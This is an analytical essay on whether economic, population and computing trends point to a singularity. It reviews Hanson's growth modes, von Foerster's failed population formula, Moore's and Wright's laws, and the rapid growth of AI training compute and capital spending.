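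Kurzweil is right that the end of one S-curve is weak evidence about the next, and Modis is surely right that a ceiling exists somewhere. Kurzweil agrees that there is a ceiling, but he calculates that physics allows further improvement by a factor of trillions. In a short reply, Vernor Vinge asks what level of computing and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. If the ceiling is above that level, progress could follow an S-curve and still lead to a technological singularity.

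Modis thinks each series has its own ceiling, so a forecaster can't use a slowdown in population or US GDP to predict where growth in computing will stop. He also suggests that population growth drives change, which would link the series, but that wouldn't give a ceiling for computing either.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, combined DeLong's estimates of world product with newer estimates of early human populations. This gave him 54 data points over two million years. He fitted three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, and joined them with a formula that allows either a sudden or a gradual switch:

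C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is output from the old mode of growth and y is output from the new one. When a is 1, total output is the sum of the two. When a is large, total output follows whichever is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly. When a is close to zero, the switch is very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. He estimated it at 0.094 for the switch to industry, perhaps because better industry also improved farming.

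| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

The speed-up for hunting is the least meaningful because Hanson measures it against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

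This model missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola missed by 10% and went to infinity in 2004. We should expect Hanson's model to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman points out that Hanson, like most people who fit such curves, doesn't say how the errors should behave if his model is true. Without that, there is no proper test of whether the better fit justifies the extra numbers. Roodman also knows of no simple set of growth equations that would produce a series of jumps, whereas Kremer's equations produce a hyperbola from assumptions about people and ideas. Even so, he thinks growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

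Recent growth doesn't fit Hanson's preferred model very well. Because the industrial mode takes over so slowly, the model gives growth of nearly 6% in 2026, on the way to almost 12%. The actual figure is about 3.1%. His alternative, a plain sum of four exponentials, missed the data by 1.8% and ends with a doubling time of 15 years, or 4.7% a year, which is closer to recent growth. When Hanson fitted it only to data up to 1900, it predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold.

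Hanson has also looked for support in archaeology. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* says growth should have accelerated smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no creative explosion 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that people made stone-tipped spears some 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought. But a hyperbola would also accelerate smoothly, so this evidence doesn't help us choose between the two models.

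### The next jump

If the next speed-up is as large as one of those in the table, Hanson's preferred model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and gets a doubling time of between a week and a month.

The date of the next growth mode is much less certain. By the article's count, output doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, which would make a new mode overdue. Brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasts 16 doublings, the next mode would begin around 2075. The dates in Hanson's original paper range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on which past mode he uses as a guide.

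There would be hardly any warning of a new growth mode in world output. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. The 6% increase would take growth from 3.1% to about 3.3%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson therefore suggests looking for small parts of the economy that already grow at the new rate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Computer hardware, with a doubling time of a year or two, could be a similar early sign today. But most fast-growing sectors slow down when the size of the whole economy limits them, so rapid growth alone doesn't identify the next mode. Hanson thinks the most likely cause of that mode would be machines that can do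 most human work, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries.

Hanson's forecast also comes closer to a mathematical singularity than it first appears. Roodman notes that the growth mode after the next one could follow within days and have a doubling time of seconds. If every mode lasts for about the same number of doublings and is about 150 times faster than the last, infinitely many modes fit into a finite time. Hanson avoids this by assuming that growth will reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

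A new growth mode can begin without faster population growth, so neither the old population hyperbola nor the slowdown since the 1960s can be used to predict when one will begin. Population could still matter, however. In a later post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson argues that innovation depends on the number of people. He expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then decline, and innovation to "grind to a halt" for centuries unless cheap human-level AI arrives before population falls too far.

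## What the population slowdown after the 1960s refuted

Von Foerster's formula is the most exact forecast anyone has drawn from the linked view. Its date has passed, so we can check the whole curve, N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, against what happened. The growth rate it implies at any date is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. That gives 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975, 2.7% in 1990, 3.8% in 2000 and 72% in 2025.

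The table compares the formula's mid-year populations with the United Nations' 2024 figures. Growth rates are yearly averages since the row above.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, UN (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | – | – |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
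| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 12% | 1.2% |

### When the curve failed

Accounts differ by about thirty years on when von Foerster's formula failed. Slate Star Codex's *1960* dates the failure to 1961, the year after he published it. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also says the formula held until the 1990s, but notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s.

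The later date comes from comparing population totals. The formula's total overtook the UN's in about 1993, but its growth rate had been wrong for much longer. In the 1960s and early 1970s, population grew faster than the formula predicted, and by 1975 the formula's total was 11% too low. Actual growth then fell below the formula's rate, and the formula's total took almost two decades to catch up with the real population. When it did, the formula's growth rate was 3% a year, about twice the true rate.

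The population growth rate fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, some eighteen years before population itself fell below the formula's figure. So 1961 is too early a date for the break, since growth was still speeding up then, and 1993 is too late. bdnews24.com's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), citing The Independent, says the formula beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. That may be true, but some of the success was luck. The formula's 1990 figure was closer than its 1975 figure only because the formula had started too low and was then growing too fast.

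After 1993 the gap widened quickly. The formula implied more than 25 billion people by 2020 (Newkey-Burden, 2026, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*), but the actual population was just under 8 billion. Shendruk calculates that, under the formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

*News just in* (Hart, 2026) describes what happened instead as a slowdown to "merely exponential growth". World population doubled from 2 to 4 billion in the 48 years from 1926 to 1974, then doubled again to 8 billion in the 48 years to 2022. Growth was less steady than these equal doubling times suggest. The rate averaged about 1.4% a year in both periods, but it mostly rose during the first and fell during the second.

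### A forecast or a warning

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster chose 13 November, his own birthday, as a joke. Cohen's more serious criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. According to Hart, women had about five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and annual births per thousand people have fallen from 32 to 16. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) concludes that people are now probably having too few children to keep the population constant in the long run.

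Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its level, and it did fall by about that much. Their paper had forecast that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Because growth slowed, that condition was not met. The slowdown therefore refuted the extrapolation but not the conditional forecast, and it did not show that the formula described the previous two thousand years badly.

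*Science* marked the anniversary with a commentary by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says that Birchenall credits the paper's modelling and early successes and describes its eventual failure, but misses the joke. According to Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, von Foerster wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to complex systems, because such systems adapt and regulate themselves. He also wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

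Rocha relies partly on his memory of a conversation, but the paper supports him, since its "peoplo-stat" is such a regulator. His reading gives little support to the linked view, however. If von Foerster meant to warn against extending curves fitted to complex systems, the warning applies both to later forecasters who extended the same curve in earnest and to people who extrapolate trends in computing.

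### A peak in place of infinity

The physicist Victor Yakovenko has tried to keep the hyperbolic model of population growth but change how it ends. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots the reciprocal of population (1/N) against time, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030, only a few years after von Foerster's date.

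Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve, with a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1693 it switched to a curve on which a population of a given size grows about four times as fast. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Elizabeth I could have forecast their singularity date to within 110 years, but if Yakovenko is right, a good forecaster in her time would have missed it by more than a thousand years.

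Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. He found that from 1700 to 2000 the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population. Cheap energy is therefore an alternative to Kremer's inventors as an explanation for the acceleration of the last three centuries. The case for it is weak so far, because a growing population burns more fuel whatever makes it grow, and because the steam engine was itself an invention.

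After 2000 the points rise above the straight line. To keep 1/N from reaching zero, Yakovenko borrowed a formula from quantum physics:

N(t) = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

Here C is 2.63 × 10¹¹ and τ is 32 years. τ has little effect long before 2030, so the formula gives nearly the same values as the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, τ keeps population from going to infinity. Population instead peaks at 8.23 billion, then falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

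The forecast peak already looks wrong. World population is around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*) and still growing by 0.83% a year, with more than three years to go before that peak. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's, but the difference is too small to make the forecast right. Hart gives the current best estimate as a peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

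The predicted collapse after 2030 has even less support. Yakovenko's formula depends on the square of (2030 − t), so its curve is symmetrical around 2030, and it gives 2062 the same population as 1998. It doesn't use birth or death rates. Like von Foerster's formula, it also matches population size much better than the growth rate. On its curve, growth is 1.2% in 1963 and peaks at 1.6% in 1998. Actual growth peaked in 1963, at over 2%.

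### Why output stopped accelerating too

The growth rate of world output stopped rising at about the same time as that of population. Output growth reached about 5% a year around the 1960s and is now 3.1%. Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *1960* argues that the demographic transition caused both changes. Alexander credits Paul Christiano with most of the good ideas in the argument.

For most of history, as Alexander describes it, a richer harvest fed more children, some of whom grew up to invent things that made the next harvest richer still. Once families stopped growing with their incomes, extra output raised living standards instead. Machines such as tractors made up for some of the missing workers, but not for the missing inventors. A rich society can still turn money into research by sending more of its people to college, which Alexander considers a poor substitute for an ever-faster-growing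 population. The loop from output to people to ideas and back to output therefore broke, and growth stopped accelerating.

Christiano adds an earlier stage, starting around 1650 in England and Holland, when he thinks technology began to improve faster than population could grow, so incomes rose. Population growth has a biological limit, however well people are fed. On this account, the Industrial Revolution left the long-run trend in total output unchanged, but growth shifted from population to income per person. The biological limit also implies that a population singularity was never possible, even if parents had kept having as many children as they could.

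One reader objected to the central graph in Alexander's essay, which plots the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020. The logarithmic scale spreads the last few decades across much of the page. When the reader counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, the recent points bunched together and a straight line passed nearly through them. This is a fair criticism of the graph, but Christiano had made another version that plots doubling time against the size of the economy. That version requires no choice of date and shows the same break around 1960.

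A bigger gap in the argument is that in Kremer's simplest equation, A′/A = b · L, the growth rate of technology depends on the size of the population, not its growth rate. The world has 2.7 times as many people as in 1960, so even with the loop broken, technology should now be advancing 2.7 times as fast, and GWP per person should be growing faster too. Instead, GWP per person grew by 2.5% in 2025, if anything slower than in the 1960s, when output grew by up to 5% a year and population by about 2%.

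Falling birth rates alone can't explain why progress stopped accelerating and became roughly steady, but the account works well once we add that ideas get harder to find. While more output led to more people, and more people to more ideas, this feedback loop was strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, so growth accelerated. After more output stopped leading to more people, research kept growing, but only fast enough to sustain roughly steady progress.

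The timing also fits poorly, because growth per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900, some sixty years before world population growth peaked. Alexander answers that a few advanced countries produce most new technology, and birth rates fell there first. This is plausible, but it means that world population was already a poor measure of the number of potential inventors well before 1960.

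### One broken link or a bad model

A defender of the linked view can say that the mechanism was right but one link in it stopped holding. This defense isn't ad hoc, because the change shows up directly in birth statistics. It also doesn't affect most of the evidence for the other links. For example, fewer births in twentieth-century Europe have no bearing on why Tasmania, with so few people, fell behind the Old World over ten thousand years.

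A sceptic can reply that a model which missed the biggest demographic change in history shouldn't be trusted about technology. The model was wrong about how the number of children responds to income, even though children are easy to count. How technology responds to the number of inventors is far harder to measure. There were also signs of the change by 1960. Birth rates in the richest countries had fallen for decades before the 1930s, although the baby boom had since raised them. Kremer included the demographic transition in his model, but only once it was well under way almost everywhere. If people can identify a wrong assumption only after it fails, the model won't help them predict the next failure.

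The defender seems to explain the past better. Without some link between people and technology, it is hard to say why growth accelerated for millennia and then stopped accelerating within decades of the fall in births. But the sceptic is right about dates, because a curve fitted to the years when the loop was working can show how strong it was but not how long it will last.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, accepts much of the mechanism but gives Roodman's forecast little weight. He initially thought Roodman's model was a better guide than standard forecasts, because it explains growth internally and uses thousands of years of data, while they assume that technology will improve at a steady rate. He changed his mind because semi-endogenous models also explain growth internally, and they account for both the steady growth since 1900 and the acceleration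 before it.

Davidson thinks the main difference is that Roodman's model in effect assumes that more output still produces more people. That has not been true since about 1880. Roodman's equations can explode with a constant population, but only if some other parameters are more extreme, and Davidson thinks the steady growth of the past century is evidence against such values.

He also objects that Roodman's model starts from too high a growth rate. The model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, and the rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold. GWP in 2020 was so large that the model's median estimate of growth that year was 7%. Growth in the leading economies was about 2%, and world growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous two decades.

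This error matters more than it might seem to, because the early doublings of the growth rate are the slow ones. Going from 2% to 7% takes about 1.8 doublings, and going from 7% to 24% takes another 1.8. The model treats the first of these steps as complete when, by the standard of the leading economies, it hasn't begun. Davidson recalculated the median date at which growth would reach 30% a year:

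| Growth in 2020 | Source of that figure | Median date of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Roodman's model | 2043 |
| 3.5% | World average over two decades | About 2075 |
| 2% | Leading economies | 2110 or later |

The simple formula for the time to a singularity, 1/((φ − 1) · r), gives much the same pattern. A 3.5-fold rise in GWP for each doubling of the growth rate means φ is about 1.55. The singularity is then 26 years away at 7% growth, 52 years at 3.5% and 91 years at 2%.

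Davidson calls these adjustments hacky and says they could go too far if recent growth has been unusually slow. But they do show that Roodman's forecast date is so early mostly because it relies on faster growth than the world has had. Anyone who had used the same method over the last few decades would have had to keep postponing the date.

He also thinks the model can't date a future explosion even in principle. It describes how quickly growth speeds up while extra output produces extra inventors. Artificial intelligence might restore that feedback loop, but nothing in the model predicts when. Davidson still finds the model useful as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically if the loop were restored.

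### Computing kept going

The best argument for treating technology separately is that population fell below its earlier growth curve while computing stayed on its own. Population growth peaked in 1963, and Gordon Moore made his first prediction about chips in 1965, so nearly all of the history of Moore's law falls in a period of slowing population growth. World output also stopped accelerating in that period. If all three were parts of one system heading for infinity together, computing should have slowed too.

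Progress in computing sped up after 1980 instead of slowing with population growth. The performance per dollar of AI chips has lately been growing at close to the average rate for computing since 1940, while population growth has fallen by more than half from its peak. A forecaster in the 1960s who extrapolated the population curve would have predicted about 131 billion people for 2025, while one who assumed that computing would keep improving by nearly 50% a year would have been roughly right.

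Other measures of technology also give a different singularity date than population does. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, fitted a hyperbola to the frequency of major technological transitions over the past 40,000 years. The fit was very close (R² = 0.99), but it put the singularity in the early 22nd century, long after the date from the population curve. This is weaker evidence than the computing record, because the transitions come from a theory that divides history into three production revolutions and splits each era into six phases. As with the milestone lists, the result depends heavily on what the compilers chose to include.

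Grinin and colleagues also think that population affects technological progress, and that the direction of the effect can change over time. They expect the ageing of the world's population to help speed up technological progress after the 2030s, and then to slow it down by the end of the century.

Computing's record refutes the idea that technology can improve quickly only while population growth is accelerating. It doesn't show that computing could keep improving without a growing supply of researchers, because that supply has always been growing. The research effort behind Moore's law grew more than four times as fast as world population. Most of the increase came from a larger share of people working on chips, and that share can keep rising for a long time after population growth slows.

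The research-effort view would have predicted only a small slowdown. With β at 0.2 for chips and λ at 1, cutting the growth of research effort by one percentage point eventually lowers the growth of chip density by five points, from 35% a year to 30%. The full effect would take well over a decade to appear, and progress in chips varies so much from year to year that a five-point change would be very hard to see.

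Babies also take time to become engineers, so the slowdown in population growth that began in the 1960s could hardly have affected the number of new researchers before the late 1980s. Even then the population was still growing, and it will probably keep growing for decades.

A proper test would need a long period in which research effort stopped growing. If computing kept improving at its old rate throughout, the case for a separate trend would be very strong. No such period has occurred since Moore made his prediction, and the population slowdown is a poor substitute for one.

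## Whether computing improves without economic growth behind it

Jurvetson thinks something outside the economy sets the pace of computing. If he is right, calculations should get cheaper every year no matter how many chips companies sell. But if chips get cheaper because companies make so many, progress depends on customers who can afford to keep buying more. These explanations are hard to tell apart because chip production has grown for as long as chips have existed. The effect of research is hard to measure for the same reason.

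### Cost against time and cost against production

In its general form, Moore's law describes any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. With c as the cost of one unit and m as the yearly rate of decline, it is:

c(t) = c₀ · e^(−mt)

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacturing, proposed that cost depends on how many planes a factory has built so far. Each doubling of that total cut the cost by about 20%. Wright's law is:

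c = c₁ · Z^(−w)

Here Z is cumulative production, and w is about 0.32 for Wright's aeroplanes. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing, though research budgets and factories also tend to grow with production.

If yearly production grows at a steady rate g, cumulative production ends up growing at g too, so Z = Z₀ · e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives:

c = c₁ · Z₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

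Cost then falls at the steady rate w · g, as it does under Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) measured these quantities for 51 products, including the five below, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* The rates compound continuously.

| Product | Growth of cumulative production (g) | Wright's exponent (w) | w · g | Actual fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
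| Transistors | 58.2% | 0.849 | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| DRAM memory chips | 63.4% | 0.680 | 43.1% | 44.6% |
| Solar panels | 31.8% | 0.380 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Beer | 14.6% | 0.235 | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 2.3% | 1.677 | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The last two columns would match closely for any product whose cost and production both followed smooth trends, even if neither affected the other, so the match does not confirm Wright's law. The exponent for isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, implies that its cost falls by 69% each time cumulative production doubles. More likely, costs fell for other reasons while production grew slowly, and the formula attributes the whole fall to that small growth.

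Moore's law and Wright's law give very different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate. If growth in transistor production fell from 58% a year to 10%, costs would still fall 50% a year under Moore's law, but only 8.5% a year under Wright's law.

### Forecasting with each law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data before a past date, then used it to predict the costs after that date. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual cost, so predicting twice the actual cost counts as the same size of error as predicting half of it.

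Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was very close behind. The gap appeared mainly in long-range forecasts, where it was borderline statistically significant. The test also supplied Wright's law with production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between the laws.

Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula from Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. When time and production rise together so smoothly, almost any split of the improvement between them will fit the past data.

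These results also weaken the idea that steady exponential progress is special to information technology. Jessika Trancik, one of Nagy's co-authors, told MIT News that information technologies improve fastest, but that many energy technologies show the same sustained exponential pattern. Kurzweil attributes the exponential improvement in computing to engineers using computers to design better computers. Beer has improved along a similar but much slower curve without that kind of feedback.

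A steady trend is still useful for forecasting while it lasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. It falls by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. With m years of past data, the typical error in the logarithm of cost after τ years is roughly:

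K · √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. Under the root, τ comes from future shocks and τ²/m comes from not knowing the true trend. For transistors, K is 0.24. A forecaster with 37 years of data would expect costs to fall about 22,000-fold over the next twenty years, with a typical error of a factor of about 3.8 in either direction. At a decline of 50% a year, that error amounts to less than three years of progress. With only five years of data, the typical error would be a factor of about 11.

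Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies and found that it described the forecast errors well once they allowed for good and bad years coming in runs. But they had started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no clear downward trend. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Electricity from new American nuclear plants became more expensive over the period they plot, while solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Time alone evidently doesn't make a technology cheaper, so anyone who thinks computing improves independently of economic growth has to explain what drives the improvement.

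### The wartime experiment

Separating the effects of time and production requires a case where production jumps for reasons unrelated to cost and then stops growing. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production in the Second World War. In peacetime, lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs can be a cause of higher production as well as a result of it. During the war, the armed forces ordered mostly what the fighting required. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders levelled off and fell later in the war.

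Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and cut production sharply by the following spring. The hours needed to build each car kept falling. Monthly output therefore cannot explain the savings, but cumulative production or the passage of time could.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data, including costs from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. For each set they estimated an equation of this form:

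Δlog c = α + β · Δlog Z

Δ means the change from one period to the next. α is the change in cost that comes with time, however much the factory makes, and β is the effect of experience, measured by cumulative production. Adding current production to the equation made very little difference.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Saving per doubling of experience | Share due to experience | Share due to time |
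|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices for branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside technological progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". The estimate from contract prices is the weakest of the three, because the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. Nobody knows exactly how much of each product factories had made before the war, and Lafond and colleagues found that different plausible assumptions about this could raise the share due to time to about 70% at most.

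Wartime production is good evidence that making more of something can reduce its cost, but weaker evidence about how much chipmaking improves with experience. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs over a few years, whereas much of the progress in computing has come from new designs over several decades.

The share due to time also supports Jurvetson less than it appears to. His claim is about progress from outside the whole economy, but the study measures progress from outside one product's factories. That includes every improvement that did not depend on making the product, such as better machine tools or ideas from other industries, and those improvements may have depended on a booming economy and heavy government spending on research.

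The share due to experience is also ambiguous, because part of it may really be due to investment, which somebody has to pay for. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of the wartime Liberty cargo ships by Peter Thompson, who found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning by doing. Shipyard workers became more productive mostly because they had more equipment.

### How much outside demand transistors needed

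Even if experience matters, computing might need little help from economic growth, because cheaper chips create their own customers. Lafond and colleagues use a simple model of Nordhaus's that can show how much. Suppose cost falls at a rate a with time and by b% for each 1% increase in experience. A price cut of 1% raises sales by ε%, and richer customers or new uses add further growth in sales of d a year. Production then grows at g = ε · m + d, and cost falls at m = a + b · g. Solving the two together gives:

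m = (a + b · d)/(1 − b · ε)

In the transistor data, production grew by 58% a year and cost fell by 50% a year, so spending grew by about 8% a year. If ε is 1, meaning customers spend the same amount on transistors whatever the price, then all of that 8% is outside growth, d.

If d dropped to zero and time alone drove progress, costs would keep falling 50% a year. If time and experience each accounted for half of the original decline, the rate would fall only to about 44%. If experience alone drove progress, the rate would take about twelve years to halve and would keep slowing without ever reaching zero.

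The slowdown is mild because falling prices generate most of the extra production. If customers responded a little more strongly to lower prices, with ε at about 1.17, experience alone could have kept transistors on their historical trend without outside growth. With ε above that, the equation would have a mathematical singularity. Economists cannot measure ε precisely enough to tell these cases apart, but progress in transistors may have depended on transistor sales and not much on growth in the rest of the economy.

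### Moore's law as a target

Many people in the chip industry attribute the steadiness of Moore's law to companies treating it as a target. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software from many suppliers. A supplier gains little by being ready two years before the others, and one that is late can delay everybody, so an agreed date helps them all.

In the early 1990s American chipmakers began publishing a shared roadmap, which became international in 1998 and continued until 2016. It gave target dates for shrinking the features on a chip over the next fifteen years and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. The chipmakers also pooled some of their research in Sematech, a consortium founded in 1987, and the US government paid about half of its early budget.

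On this view, chips improved on schedule because companies spent whatever was needed to keep to it. When shrinking transistors became harder, they hired more researchers and built more expensive factories. The 18-fold rise in research effort reported by Bloom and colleagues fits this account well. Steady growth in chip density can therefore depend on steeply rising spending, and it would slow if the money ran out.

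A target can't make something physically possible, though. To double the number of transistors on a chip, engineers shrink each side of a transistor by about 30%, and they could repeat this for decades. Carmakers have no comparable way to keep doubling fuel efficiency. Chip companies also wanted faster clock speeds, and raised them from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000. Speeds then levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz because chips were getting too hot.

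The target also came too late to explain the start of the trend. Computing had been improving rapidly since about 1940, according to Nordhaus's figures, and Moore made his first prediction in 1965. Coordination is a good explanation of why progress was so regular, but its speed must have depended more on the physics of small switches and what people were willing to pay for them.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets for AI

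Progress in AI has depended much more on rising spending than progress in transistors did. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in the computation used to train leading language models. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from bigger budgets and one quarter from cheaper computing.

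If budgets stopped growing but chips kept improving at the same rate, training computation would increase about sevenfold in five years, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the current pace. Forecasts that extrapolate training computation therefore depend mostly on investors' willingness to keep paying for the growth.

Epoch AI also divides the growth since 2018 by physical cause instead of by cost:

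| Cause | Growth per year | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| More chips per training run | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |

Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile, and that training runs for leading models will reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. Companies could make up for this by using more chips at once, but that would require spending to rise even faster.

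Spending matters less for the total supply of AI computing than for the largest training runs. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar leaves spending growth of about 68% a year, which accounts for a little over half of the increase. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses company accounts and gives a similar figure of 70% a year for growth in capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle after GPT-4 came out in 2023.

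The AI boom is also a rough test of Wright's law, since demand for AI chips jumped after the release of ChatGPT. If experience drives down the cost of computing, progress should have sped up. So far it hasn't clearly done so, as performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, about the same as the long-run average. Under Wright's law with the exponent for transistors, a 2.5-fold yearly rise in production would increase performance per dollar about 2.2-fold a year.

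This somewhat supports the view that time matters more than sales, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. New chip designs take years to develop, so the effect may not have appeared yet. The figures also use prices, not manufacturing costs. Most of the spending goes to Nvidia, which earns a relatively high margin, according to Epoch AI. When buyers compete for scarce chips, the seller can keep the savings from cheaper production.

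### Ten per cent of world output

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the total could exceed $700 billion in 2026, and later company plans imply about $725 billion, which would be 77% more than in 2025. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives a lower figure of $359 billion for 2025, but both 2025 figures are more than ten times the $31 billion that the same companies spent a decade ago.

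The IMF forecast in October 2025 that world output in 2026 would be about $124 trillion at market exchange rates, so the four companies' spending is about 0.6% of world output. The table assumes that world output grows by 5% a year, including inflation, and that the companies' spending keeps growing by 77% a year.

| Year | Capital spending ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) | Share of world output |
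|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 124 | 0.6% |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 137 | 1.7% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 151 | 4.7% |
| 2031 | 12.5 | 158 | 7.9% |
| 2032 | 22.2 | 166 | 13.3% |

Spending would pass 10% of world output in 2032. If world output were 5% larger, that would happen only about five weeks later. Spending would also pass 10% in 2032 if it grew 70% a year, but not until about 2037 or 2038 if it grew at the roughly 36% a year implied by Axios's figures for the past decade.

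Some of this spending is not on AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, for example. But companies other than these four build data centres too. Epoch AI estimates that total capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, and thinks that accelerating the build-out would require "dramatic economic changes".

Some individual companies are growing even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, and Anthropic's is quadrupling. At that rate, Anthropic alone would be spending 10% of world output by about the end of 2030.

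The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from houses to power stations. The four companies would take half of that investment in 2032 and nearly all of it a year later. Other industries would have to give up most of their investment, or households would have to save far more of their income.

Insufficient revenue would probably stop the growth before then. Poleg, who tracks the accounts of the four companies and Oracle, finds that their capital spending has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. Companies can cover the gap for a while from profits and borrowing, but lenders will eventually want evidence that customers can pay. Spending of $22 trillion a year would exceed China's current output, so the customers would have to make up most of the world economy.

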